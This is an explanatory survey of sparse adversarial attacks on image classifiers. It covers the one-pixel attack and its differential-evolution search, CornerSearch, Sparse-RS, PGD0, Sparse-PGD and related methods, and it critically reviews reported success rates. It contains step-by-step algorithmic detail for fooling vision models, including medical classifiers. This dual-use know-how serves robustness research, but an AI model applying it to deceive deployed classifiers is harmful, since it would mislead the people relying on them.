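In all these results, the attacker has the target network's gradients, but an attacker can also compute gradients on one network and use the resulting image against another. With the ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD images on a separately trained copy and found that the original classified only 6.6% of them correctly. The original classified 27.5% correctly under FGSM with full access to it, so the extra steps helped the attacker more than direct access did.

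Transfer is harder between networks of different designs. Awad and colleagues used four small, ordinarily trained ImageNet networks to attack eight larger ones, and each group included a vision transformer. Their attack keeps PGD's signed steps and projection, but it combines gradients from progressively brighter versions of the image and carries them over from step to step. The attacker never queried the larger networks, which correctly classified an average of 32.88% of the altered images at 16/255.

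## How does the one-pixel attack work, and how often does it succeed?

An attacker who may change only one pixel has to choose only its position and colour, but the input gradient is a poor guide to that choice. The gradient describes the effect of slightly changing a colour value, whereas the most damaging change may be large, such as turning a dark pixel bright yellow. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, therefore searched by trial and error. Their attack submits altered images to the network, reads the class probabilities, and keeps the changes that work best. This makes it a black-box attack, although it needs the probabilities and not just the predicted label.

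Write f_c(x) for the probability that the network gives to class c on image x. The targeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise f_target(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ 1

where the l0 count is a number of pixels. The untargeted attack minimises f_true(x + δ) instead, the probability of the true class. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion one-pixel changes to choose from.

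PGD with an l-infinity budget searches a small box around the original image in the space of possible images. The one-pixel attack searches 1,024 thin slices of that space, one for each pixel, which pass through the original image and extend to the limits of the colour range. According to Su and colleagues, only Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had used single-pixel changes before, as the starting point for an attack on about 30 pixels. They had not measured how often one pixel was enough.

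### Five numbers and 400 candidates

A candidate is a list of five numbers: the x and y coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. Su and colleagues improved a population of candidates using differential evolution, a general-purpose search method. Storn and Price (1997) proposed it in *Differential Evolution* for functions that are non-linear or have no derivative. In their own tests, it found the lowest point of every function, while two methods based on simulated annealing each missed some.

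The one-pixel attack uses it as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. The coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in the image, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Query the network on each altered image and record the candidate's fitness. For a targeted attack this is the probability of the target class, and for a direct untargeted attack it is the probability of the true class, which should be low.
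3. For each of the 400 candidates, now called parents, combine three randomly chosen members of the population into a child.
4. Query the network on the child. If the child is fitter than its parent it takes the parent's place, and otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.

In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the search ends early if the probability of the target class exceeds 50%. In the untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it ends early if the probability of the true class drops below 5%. Whether or not the search ends early, the attack succeeds only if the wrong class has the higher probability.

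About a third of the colour values drawn in step 1 will be below 0 or above 255. Su and colleagues do not say how they brought these values back into range. Clipping them, the usual remedy, would set many colour channels in the first population to exactly 0 or 255.

Suppose one parent in a targeted attack raises the probability of the target class to 0.08, an invented figure. In one generation, the search picks three other candidates, A, B and C. It subtracts C from B, multiplies the difference by a constant F, which Su and colleagues set to 0.5, and adds the result to A.

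| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| A | 15 | 9 | 30 | 220 | 60 |
| B | 22 | 14 | 180 | 100 | 240 |
| C | 18 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.5 × (B − C) | 2 | −3 | 60 | −20 | 20 |
| Child | 17 | 6 | 90 | 200 | 80 |

The child changes the pixel at (17, 6) to medium green. If the network gives the target class a probability of 0.11, the child replaces the parent. If the probability is 0.05, the algorithm discards the child and keeps the parent at (12, 20) for the next generation. It also compares each of the other 399 parents with its own child, so one generation takes 400 queries.

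The step size depends on the difference between B and C, so it changes as the search proceeds. In the first generation, the candidates are spread across the image, B and C are usually far apart, and the children land far from A. Once most of the surviving candidates have gathered around a few promising pixels and colours, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Because each child competes with only one parent, a single very good candidate can't take over the population immediately.

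### A misprinted sign

The update formula in the one-pixel paper is x_r1 + F(x_r2 + x_r3), but the plus sign inside the brackets should be a minus, because Storn and Price's original method adds "the weighted difference between two population vectors to a third vector".

The plus is almost certainly a misprint. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), a follow-up on five-pixel attacks, prints it again but describes the bracketed term as the difference between two individuals. The printed formula would also search poorly. With the numbers above, it would put the child at x = 35, outside an image 32 pixels wide, with a green value of 340. If the starting coordinates were spread evenly between 1 and 32, the first generation of children would have an average coordinate of 33. A reimplementation of the attack should use a minus sign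 instead.

Standard differential evolution also includes crossover, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the child before the two compete. The one-pixel attack leaves this out, which seems to make little difference to its success rate. In the 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues tried nine crossover settings, which copied the position, the colour, both or neither with different probabilities, and the success rate stayed between 70.86% and 72.29%. Their explanation is that a position and a colour work only as a pair, so copying one of them into another candidate usually spoils it.

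### Success rates on altered and clean images

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The All Convolutional Network (AllConv) has no pooling layers, Network in Network (NiN) uses small networks in place of simple filters, and VGG16 is a plain stack of 16 layers. They also attacked AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for image recognition, on ImageNet photographs resized to 227 by 227 pixels.

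| Images | Network | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | NiN | 23.15% | 72.85% | 75.02% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% | 65.25% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 3.56% | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | NiN | 4.93% | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 6.00% | 31.40% | 53.58% |
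| ImageNet | AlexNet | – | 16.04% | 22.91% |

Confidence is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class after a successful attack. The Kaggle rows use 500 images per network, the original CIFAR-10 rows use 500 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted attacks, and the ImageNet row uses 150.

People usually quote the Kaggle figures. These are the highest, and Su and colleagues put the average of the three untargeted rates, 68.36%, in their abstract. They also mentioned the original test set there, but not its success rates.

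Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, offers a test set of 300,000 CIFAR-10 images. Su and colleagues found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred images in it, and some with a few random bad pixels. Nobody has released the procedure that produced these alterations. Su and colleagues chose the set because real images may also contain unknown noise. But a network assigns lower confidence to its prediction for a blurred or clipped image even before the attack, so a smaller perturbation can change that prediction.

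They also kept the images that the networks had misclassified, and treated each network's prediction as the true label. A changed prediction therefore counted as a success even when the original prediction was wrong, and conceivably even when the new one was right. By the definition of an adversarial example, the attacker should start from a correct prediction.

These misclassified images explain only a small part of the high rates. AllConv's stated accuracy is 86.94%, so it would have misclassified about 13% of its sample before the attack. Even if the attack had changed all those predictions, excluding them would lower its success rate only from 68.7% to 64.0%. The same calculation gives 69.0% for NiN and 57.3% for VGG16. Su and colleagues point to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on clean images to explain the difference from the original test set.

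For the second experiment, Su and colleagues also removed a pooling layer from NiN and a normalisation step from AllConv, and they cut the search for targeted attacks to 300 candidates and 50 generations. They justified the cut by saying that the Kaggle attacks always succeeded in early generations. But their averages correspond to 31, 40 and 50 generations on the three networks, so the shorter search may have missed some targeted attacks.

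Even so, the rates of 22.6% to 35.2% better measure how vulnerable these networks were. The attack started from unaltered images that the networks had classified correctly, and the test set is standard, which allows comparison with other attacks. Su and colleagues also used this experiment's figures to compare the attack with FGSM.

Su and colleagues measured untargeted success rates in two ways. On the Kaggle images, they ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. On the original test set, they used the same method but also ran a direct untargeted attack, which produced the figures in the table. The nine-target method gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% on that set, so a single direct search did about as well as nine targeted ones.

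Some classes are much easier to confuse than others. Changing one pixel often made the network classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For any two classes, the number of successful attacks was usually similar in both directions, but there were exceptions. On the original test set, ships were misclassified as airplanes far more often than airplanes were as ships. In one rare case, different one-pixel changes to the same picture of a dog made AllConv put it into each of the nine other classes, each time with almost 100% confidence.

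The ImageNet result is the weakest evidence of the three. With 150 images, a rate of 16% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 23%. The published 16.04% can't be an exact share of 150 images, since 24 successes would give 16.00% and 25 would give 16.67%. Su and colleagues don't state whether they left out misclassified images, which matters for a network with 57.26% accuracy. They also give the average confidence as 22.91% in one place and 5.53% in another. Both values are low because the search was designed only to reduce the probability of the true class, whichever of the other 999 classes replaced it as the top prediction.

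The success rates for both CIFAR-10 and larger images are lower limits on the share of vulnerable images, because a failed search doesn't prove that no effective pixel exists. An image of 227 by 227 pixels offers about 50 times as many one-pixel changes as a CIFAR-10 image, but Su and colleagues kept the same number of queries because they were short of time. A longer search might have succeeded on more of the large images, so the results don't establish that large images resist the attack.

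### Cost and size of the change

| Network | Average queries | Average change per colour value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 16,000 | 123 |
| NiN | 12,400 | 133 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 145 |
| AlexNet | 25,600 | 158 |

The one-pixel attack's reported averages range from 12,400 to 25,600 queries, whereas a 20-step PGD attack needs 20 gradient computations. Su and colleagues define the figure as the average number of queries needed to produce an adversarial image. If it covers only successful searches, as this wording suggests, the average over all searches is much higher, because a failed search uses all of its roughly 40,000 queries. On AllConv and the Kaggle images, where one targeted search in five succeeds, the average search would then take about 35,000 queries, and each success would take about 178,000, counting the failed searches.

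The attacker doesn't need gradients, which helps when the network is not differentiable or can only be queried. But an online service could easily notice the tens of thousands of nearly identical images that the attack sends.

An average change of 123 levels out of 255 is almost half the brightness range in every channel. A change of that size in all three channels has an l2 norm of 0.84, and a change of 145 levels has a norm of 0.98. These norms are roughly half that of a dense change of 8/255 on the same small image, and well above the l2 budget of 0.5 in the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark. The fitness function does not penalise strong colours, so the search does not favour subtle ones.

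The changed pixel often stands out in a CIFAR-10 thumbnail. Writers often call the change imperceptible, which is more plausible for a large photograph. In their follow-up, Su and colleagues conceded that the change can be hard to hide because all of it falls on one pixel.

### How much better than guessing?

A simple baseline is to recolour random pixels and see whether the prediction changes. Su and colleagues tried this on the Kaggle images:

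| Network | Differential evolution | Random search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 19.0 points |
| NiN | 72.85% | 41.72% | 31.1 points |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 48.0 points |

The paper gives two incompatible counts of random tries. In one paragraph, the random search "repeats 100 times" for each image. In the next, differential evolution and random search both use 80,000 evaluations. The 80,000 figure doesn't match the attack's own settings either, because 400 candidates over 100 generations make 40,000 queries, and nine such searches make 360,000.

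The two readings lead to different conclusions. If 100 random tries were enough to change half of AllConv's predictions, effective pixels must be common, as Su and colleagues conclude for both AllConv and NiN. An image would have an even chance of being misclassified within 100 tries if only 0.7% of its possible one-pixel changes worked. But on this reading, differential evolution would have had hundreds of times as many tries as random search, so its higher success rate would be weak evidence of the method's merit.

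If random search had 80,000 tries, the comparison is fairer and differential evolution is clearly the better search, especially on VGG16. Effective pixels could then be very rare, and the baseline would not support the claim that they are common. The paper includes no random baseline for the original test set, where it would be most informative.

A search gains more over guessing when good candidates lie near other good candidates. The evidence that they do is mixed. Su and colleagues tracked the probability of the true class over 100 generations and saw it fall smoothly on some images and drop abruptly between two generations on others. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes the loss of the one-pixel attack as having only weak structure. When the loss changes gradually, a search can refine a colour or move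 to a neighbouring pixel, but it can find an isolated effective pixel only by luck.

### Three and five pixels

Su and colleagues also tested three-pixel and five-pixel attacks on the Kaggle images. With three pixels, untargeted attacks succeeded 86.53% of the time and targeted attacks 40.57%. With five, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%. According to the table's caption, the three-pixel attack was on AllConv and the five-pixel attack on NiN, but according to the main text, both were on AllConv. If the caption is right, the figures can't show whether the benefit of changing more pixels levels off after three, because the networks differ.

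If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel results can each be compared with the one-pixel result for the same network. On AllConv, changing three pixels instead of one raised untargeted success from 68.71% to 86.53% and doubled targeted success. On NiN, changing five pixels instead of one raised untargeted success from 72.85% to 86.34% and targeted success from 23.15% to 44.00%.

The 2018 follow-up asked whether five pixels could do the work of one with weaker colours. Su and colleagues changed the fitness function, which the search now minimises, to

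0.25 × (probability of the true class) + 0.75 × (size of the colour change)

With F = 0.1, the five-pixel attack changed 71.86% of AllConv's predictions, 77.64% of NiN's and 56.49% of VGG16's. The average change per colour value was only 15 to 23 levels. On AllConv it was 20.44, which gives an l1 norm of about 1.2, not far below the 1.4 of the average one-pixel change. If the change is spread evenly, its l2 norm is about 0.31, compared with 0.84 for the one-pixel change. Using five pixels thus made the change to each pixel much less conspicuous. Raising F to 0.5 increased the success rates by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points and made the changes stronger.

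On 250 ImageNet images, the five-pixel attack changed 31.87% of AlexNet's predictions with an average change of only 2.36 levels. A change this small to five of 51,529 pixels can only alter predictions that were already almost tied, and AlexNet's average confidence in the new class was 14.88%. The attack also starts from the class the network predicts, even if that class is wrong. For both reasons, 31.87% shouldn't be read as the success rate on images that AlexNet classified correctly and confidently.

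### Faster searches

Later researchers have mostly tried to find the pixel with fewer queries. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published between 2017 and 2026, most commonly using differential evolution as the search method. Others used genetic algorithms, which create new candidates by mixing and mutating old ones, or particle swarms, in which each candidate moves towards the best positions found so far. Another method, CMA-ES, repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the best candidates and samples new ones from it.

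The success rates in the review range from 26% to 50% for CMA-ES on traffic signs and handwritten digits, and from 26% to 77% for particle swarms on photographs of facial expressions. Genetic algorithms succeed about 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. These rates can't be used to rank the methods because the datasets, networks and goals all differ, as Morshed and colleagues acknowledge. They call for tests of several search methods on the same networks and images.

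*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* compares several search methods, including a rerun of differential evolution from a public software library, in untargeted one-pixel attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images. This sample is more than six times as large as the one in the first ImageNet test.

The same paper points out that the search shrinks if each colour channel may take only m values. An image of height H and width W with C channels then has m^C × H × W possible one-pixel changes. With two values per channel, fully off and fully on, each pixel has eight possible colours, so a CIFAR-10 image has 8,192 candidates. An attacker could try them all with fewer queries than differential evolution used on average. This would miss any attack that needs an intermediate colour, but the large average changes in the first study suggest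 that strong colours often work. A 227 by 227 image has about 412,000 candidates, so large images still need a more efficient search.

An MNIST image is a greyscale digit with 784 pixels and 256 possible levels for each. That allows about 200,000 one-pixel changes, few enough to try them all and find out whether any one-pixel attack exists. The review includes a program by Nam and Kil (2023) that runs such searches on graphics processors.

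Morshed and colleagues describe four methods that aim at speed:

- CriPI, by Quan and colleagues (2021), first identifies the pixels that matter most to the prediction. It took about one minute per image, seven times faster than differential evolution.
- OPPSLA, by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), automatically writes a short program that guides the attack, and needed a third as many queries as differential evolution.
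- RISOPA, by Nam and colleagues (2024), combines evolutionary search with hints from gradients and ran 57 times faster, with a similar success rate.
- OPA4HR, by Nam and colleagues (2026), is meant for high-resolution images. It estimates slopes from the differences between query results, and cut the number of queries by about half.

These figures come from the review. Its text gives CriPI's success rate on CIFAR-10 as 83%, but one of its tables shows that this rate is for changing five pixels. The same table lists partial access to the model as a requirement of RISOPA, so the speed-up does not come purely from better black-box search. Seconds and queries also measure different things, since a better graphics card makes an attack faster without reducing the number of queries.

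### What the 32 studies have tested

The evidence since 2017 comes mostly from tests of older convolutional networks on small images, chiefly from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Morshed and colleagues rate only four of the 32 studies as using highly diverse data. They consider 28 reproducible, although only two provide complete code.

Residual networks (ResNets) appear in many of the studies. According to the review, these networks and the related DenseNets partly resist the attack. This is plausible but not established, because the studies it covers did not test all the networks under the same conditions. OPA4HR's test networks included a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121.

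Medical images have given some of the highest success rates. Korpihalkola and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that detects dividing cells in tissue samples, using patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In 91% of cases, according to the review, changing one pixel lowered the network's confidence in a finding of cancer, in one instance from 0.96 to 0.10. Making normal tissue look like cancer was harder. The review also reports that blacking out one pixel reduced a medical classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%, a success rate of about 22% on the images the classifier had originally got right.

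The first study does not support several of the review's broader claims. Morshed and colleagues write that changing a single pixel "can reliably induce high-confidence misclassification", but on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues succeeded about a quarter to a third of the time, with an average confidence between 54% and 60%. Morshed and colleagues also attribute the lower success rate on ImageNet to its larger and richer images. However, Su and colleagues also changed the network and the fitness function for that experiment, and used no more queries to search a far larger space.

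Some of its references are wrong too. One table attributes a success rate of 58.68% on LeNet, an early digit-reading network, to the paper by Su and colleagues, who never tested LeNet. The account of how the 32 studies were chosen is also hard to follow. Three databases returned 3,929 records, 3,113 of them from Google Scholar, and the review reports removing 3,647 as duplicates. That is possible only if the Google Scholar results included thousands of repeats. The review is a useful guide to which experiments exist, but its numbers need checking against the original papers.

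The review's most important finding is that none of the 32 studies measured whether a vision transformer's division of the image into patches protects it against one-pixel changes. The studies also lacked standardised results for CLIP or similar models. Morshed and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a transformer might dilute the effect of one pixel by merging it with the rest of its patch. However, a chart of vulnerable applications elsewhere in the review lists transformers among the networks that reduce the effect of a single pixel, as if someone had already shown it.

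## How do attacks on a few pixels use gradients or search?

There are only 1,024 ways to choose one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, but about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten, which is too many to try even before considering colours. An attack that can change up to k pixels (an l0 budget of k) therefore needs a good way to choose them. Some methods adapt PGD to the pixel budget, others search by trial and error, and a few combine the two.

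### Why a pixel budget is hard for gradients

PGD with an l-infinity budget clips each colour value separately. With an l0 budget, the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and resets the others to their original colours. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, derived this projection and used it to build an attack called PGD0.

Take a greyscale image of four pixels, a budget of k = 2 and some invented gradient steps:

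| Change from the original | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| After projection | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After the second step | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| After projection | 0.32 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |

Both steps raise pixel 4 by 0.20, but the projection after each step resets that change to zero. Without the resets, the change would have reached 0.40, the largest of any pixel. The attack keeps the changes to pixels 1 and 3 because they were slightly larger after the first step.

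A point between two permitted perturbations may also not be permitted. If k = 1, the attacker may change pixel 1 by 0.4 or pixel 2 by 0.4, but the point halfway between these perturbations changes both pixels by 0.2, which exceeds the one-pixel limit. Under the l-infinity and l2 norms, every point between two permitted perturbations is permitted, so an attack can move gradually from one to the other.

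Croce and Hein rank each pixel by the square of its proposed change minus the square of the part that would fall outside the colour range. A pixel at 0.9 with a proposed rise of 0.5 can rise by only 0.1, so it scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. It ranks below a pixel at 0.5 with a proposed rise of 0.4, which fits completely and scores 0.16. For colour images, they sum the squares over the three colour values.

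Very long steps help a discarded pixel return. On CIFAR-10, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran PGD0 with steps that would move the average colour value by 0.5, half the full range, before projection. PGD under an l-infinity budget usually takes steps of about 2/255.

### From saliency maps to CornerSearch

Two older white-box attacks avoid the projection. JSMA (2016) uses gradients to build a saliency map, an estimate of how much each colour value affects the prediction, and then changes the most influential values. SparseFool (2019) approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and searches for a perturbation that crosses it with a small l1 norm. A small l1 norm tends to give few changes, but SparseFool doesn't minimise their number directly.

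CornerSearch, the second attack in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, uses no gradients. Its name refers to the corners of the colour cube, the eight colours with each channel fully off or fully on. The attack works as follows:

1. For each pixel, make eight copies of the image, each with that pixel set to one of the corner colours.
2. Query the network on every copy, and stop if any of them changes the prediction.
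3. For each wrong class, rank the copies by how far they raise its score relative to the score of the original class. Make one more ranking for a change to any wrong class.
4. Draw k of the top 100 changes in a ranking, apply them together and query the network again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times for each ranking, starting with k = 2 and gradually increasing k until the prediction changes or k reaches a set limit.

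Step 4 is more likely to draw changes ranked near the top. With 100 changes, the top-ranked one has a 1.99% chance of being drawn and the last one has a 0.01% chance.

The first pass tries every extreme colour at every pixel, changing one pixel at a time, which takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10. It takes 1,568 on MNIST, where a pixel can only be turned black or white, and 401,408 on a 224 by 224 photograph. Croce and colleagues say a full run on CIFAR-10 takes more than 17,000 queries.

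If the difference between two class scores were a linear function of the pixel's colour, a corner of the RGB cube would always be the best choice. CornerSearch can therefore miss an effective pixel only where the scores are nonlinear enough for an intermediate colour to work better. As a result, it may find a two-pixel attack on an image when changing one pixel would be enough.

The nearest evidence on intermediate values comes from dense attacks. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, 70.43% of the changes under l-infinity budgets were at the limit, +ε or −ε. The rest were smaller, even though these budgets cover a far shorter range than black to white. Still, CornerSearch's high success rate suggests that attackers seldom need intermediate colours when they can change several pixels.

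Croce and Hein compared the attacks on Network in Network, an architecture from the one-pixel study, which they retrained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and counted only those the network had classified correctly.

| Attack | Access | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Gradients | 100% | 47 | 99.6% | 46 |
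| SparseFool | Gradients | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack | Gradients | 100% | 11 | 87.9% | 44 |
| Pointwise Attack | Queries | 100% | 3 | 92.35% | 8 |
| CornerSearch | Queries | 99.56% | 2 | 97.38% | 7 |

The Pointwise Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and restores as many original pixels as it can. On CIFAR-10, the attacks that don't use gradients needed far fewer pixels than the three that do, although counting pixels puts JSMA at a disadvantage because it selects single colour values.

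CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.19 seconds for PGD0 at one pixel budget. On photographs of 50,176 pixels, CornerSearch took almost 16 minutes per image.

### Sparse-RS

Croce and colleagues designed Sparse-RS to avoid that first pass over every pixel. It fixes k in advance and improves a whole set of k pixels by random search:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
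2. Query the network and record the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score.
3. Replace some of the k pixels with new random ones, again in random corner colours, and leave the rest as they are.
4. Query the network again. Keep the new set if the margin has fallen, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, replacing fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the margin becomes negative or the queries run out.

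In the untargeted ImageNet attacks with 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, the search first replaced seven or eight pixels at a time, then one at a time from query 4,000 onwards. Every candidate has exactly k altered pixels, so the search doesn't need the projection that hampers PGD0.

If k = 1, Sparse-RS replaces its only altered pixel at each step, so it samples randomly from the 8,192 candidates that CornerSearch would try exhaustively. Sparse-RS works better with larger k because it can keep useful pixels while replacing others.

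Croce and colleagues also analysed the search mathematically for a linear model with inputs of 0 or 1. Let d be the number of inputs, and suppose the attacker wants k of the m most harmful ones. If the search replaces one input at a time, the expected number of queries is less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

A 224 by 224 image has d = 150,528 colour values. Finding 50 of the 15,000 most harmful values takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average, while measuring the effect of every value separately would take about 150,000. Deep networks aren't linear, but the calculation shows why a random search can succeed quickly if it only needs good pixels rather than the best ones.

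The experiments used 500 ImageNet images and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks with standard training. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks that altered 50 pixels, counting only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, adapted to ImageNet | Gradients | 24% | 22% |
| PGD0 | Gradients | 83% | 76% |
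| PGD0 with estimated gradients | 10,000 queries | 49% | 38% |
| CornerSearch | 600,000 queries | 76% | 64% |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 queries | 98% | 95% |

Croce and colleagues published total error rates for JSMA, CornerSearch and PGD0 with true gradients. The table converts them using the networks' error rates before the attack, about 24% and 22%. The CornerSearch figures are rougher because they come from only 100 images.

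Sparse-RS beat PGD0 by 15 to 19 points without access to gradients. On VGG-16 it used 737 queries on average, but half the images needed no more than 88.

Gradient attacks are more competitive when the budget counts single colour values. With 50 colour values, the best gradient attack, PDPGD, succeeded on about 86% of images on VGG-16 and 84% on ResNet-50, while Sparse-RS reached 91% and 86%. In targeted attacks with 150 colour values, PDPGD did better on both networks, with 92.8% and 94.2% against 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS. Gradients can therefore help under an l0 budget, but only if the attack chooses positions well.

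### Sparse-PGD and sigma-zero

Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, note that PGD0 tends to get stuck in local optima. They describe Sparse-PGD, which addresses the problem by storing the size of each change separately from the decision to use it. The perturbation is the product of a magnitude, which holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, and a mask, which is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attack works as follows:

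1. Give every pixel a proposed colour change and a continuous score.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the others.
3. Multiply the proposed changes by the mask, add the result to the image and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Use the gradient to update the proposed changes and the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the prediction changes or the attack reaches its limit.

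In the four-pixel example, pixel 4 would no longer restart from zero after each projection. Its score could keep rising while the pixel was outside the mask, until it displaced pixel 1 or pixel 3.

The attack can update its proposed colour changes with the projected gradient, which changes them only for pixels in the mask. It can instead use the unprojected gradient, which also updates them for pixels outside the mask, so that a pixel entering the mask already has a suitable colour.

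*Sparse-PGD* (2024) ran the attack for 10,000 iterations in its comparisons. It also combined five attacks into Sparse-AutoAttack, a counterpart to AutoAttack for pixel budgets. The five include a version of Sparse-PGD for each gradient, and Sparse-RS.

Sigma-zero, which Cinà and others introduced in 2025, replaces the l0 count with a smooth approximation that a gradient method can reduce directly. The slope of the true count can't guide such a method, because the count stays the same when a change shrinks from 0.50 to 0.01 and drops only when the change reaches exactly zero.

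ATOS, an attack by Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, applies the same idea with its own smooth count:

Σᵢ (1 − exp(−δᵢ² / 2σ²))

A small σ makes each term close to 1 for any change that isn't tiny, so the sum approaches the l0 count. A large σ makes the sum behave like the square of the l2 norm. If σ is 0.1, a change of 0.5 adds 1.00 to the sum and a change of 0.05 adds 0.12. The slope of the penalty is 4.4 at 0.05 and 0.0002 at 0.5, so reducing the sum pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost untouched.

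ATOS searches for a perturbation in these steps:

1. Take the most probable wrong class as the current target.
2. Add up the cross-entropy loss for that target, the smooth count, and a smooth approximation of the largest single change, with a weight on each of the last two.
3. Change the perturbation to lower this total, keeping the image within the valid colour range.
4. Repeat, and finally round the colour values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image.

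The weight on the smooth count determines how strongly the attack penalises extra changes. The attacker doesn't set the number of altered pixels, k, in advance, so it can differ between images.

### From one pixel to ten or twenty

On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, most of the increase in success comes with the first few pixels:

| Pixels | Network | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three convolutional networks, 2017 | Differential evolution | 23% to 35% |
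| Up to 2 | Network in Network, 2019 | CornerSearch | About half or more |
| 10 | Convolutional network, 2019 | CornerSearch | 98% |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10, 2025 | BruSLe | 98.7% |
| Up to 50 | Network in Network, 2019 | CornerSearch | 99.56% |

The two-pixel figure follows from CornerSearch's median. The networks differ from row to row, so the table shows the general pattern rather than a curve for one classifier.

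In 2019, Croce and Hein tested CornerSearch on 500 images with an ordinary network that had an accuracy of 88.38%. With ten pixels allowed, the attack reduced accuracy to 2.2%, so allowing twenty could lower it by at most another 2.2 points.

A weaker attack would have made the same network look much more robust. With ten pixels, the network's accuracy was 7.0% under PGD0, 15.2% under the Pointwise Attack and 57.0% under SparseFool. These correspond to success rates of roughly 92%, 83% and 36%.

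MNIST digits need more altered pixels. By changing 15 pixels, PGD0 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.17% to 3.6%, while CornerSearch reduced it to 9.2%. Random search and testing corner colours therefore don't always produce the stronger attack.

On ImageNet, Sparse-RS had a success rate of 98% against VGG-16 and 95% against ResNet-50 when it could change 50 pixels, and 100% against both when it could change 150. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. Large images look more vulnerable than small ones when attacks are compared by the share of pixels changed, but less vulnerable when they are compared by the number.

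The number of classes also affects the ImageNet figures, because with 1,000 classes, changing one dog breed to another counts as a success. Croce and Hein also attacked a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes into nine broad ones. With 100 altered pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD0 on 39.3%. Part of the difference from the ImageNet figures may come from the stronger search in Sparse-RS, but crossing between broad categories is also harder.

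Wang and colleagues give more recent figures in their comparison with BruSLe, a 2024 black-box attack that uses a Bayesian method to choose pixels. Each attack could make up to 20,000 queries, and BruSLe changed 50 pixels in each ImageNet image.

| Network | BruSLe success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.3% | 391 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 913 |
| ViT-Base, 16 by 16 patches | 98.6% | 1,509 |

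These results partly answer the question about vision transformers that the one-pixel studies left open. The transformer took more queries to attack than either convolutional network, but dividing the image into patches didn't protect it against 50 altered pixels. Changing one pixel might still affect it less than it affects the convolutional networks.

### Limiting the colour change as well

Ten pixels in extreme colours are easy to see on a thumbnail, so some attacks limit both the number of pixels and the change to each. Croce and Hein first tried a fixed limit on the change to each colour value, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, but the changes were still visible on plain backgrounds.

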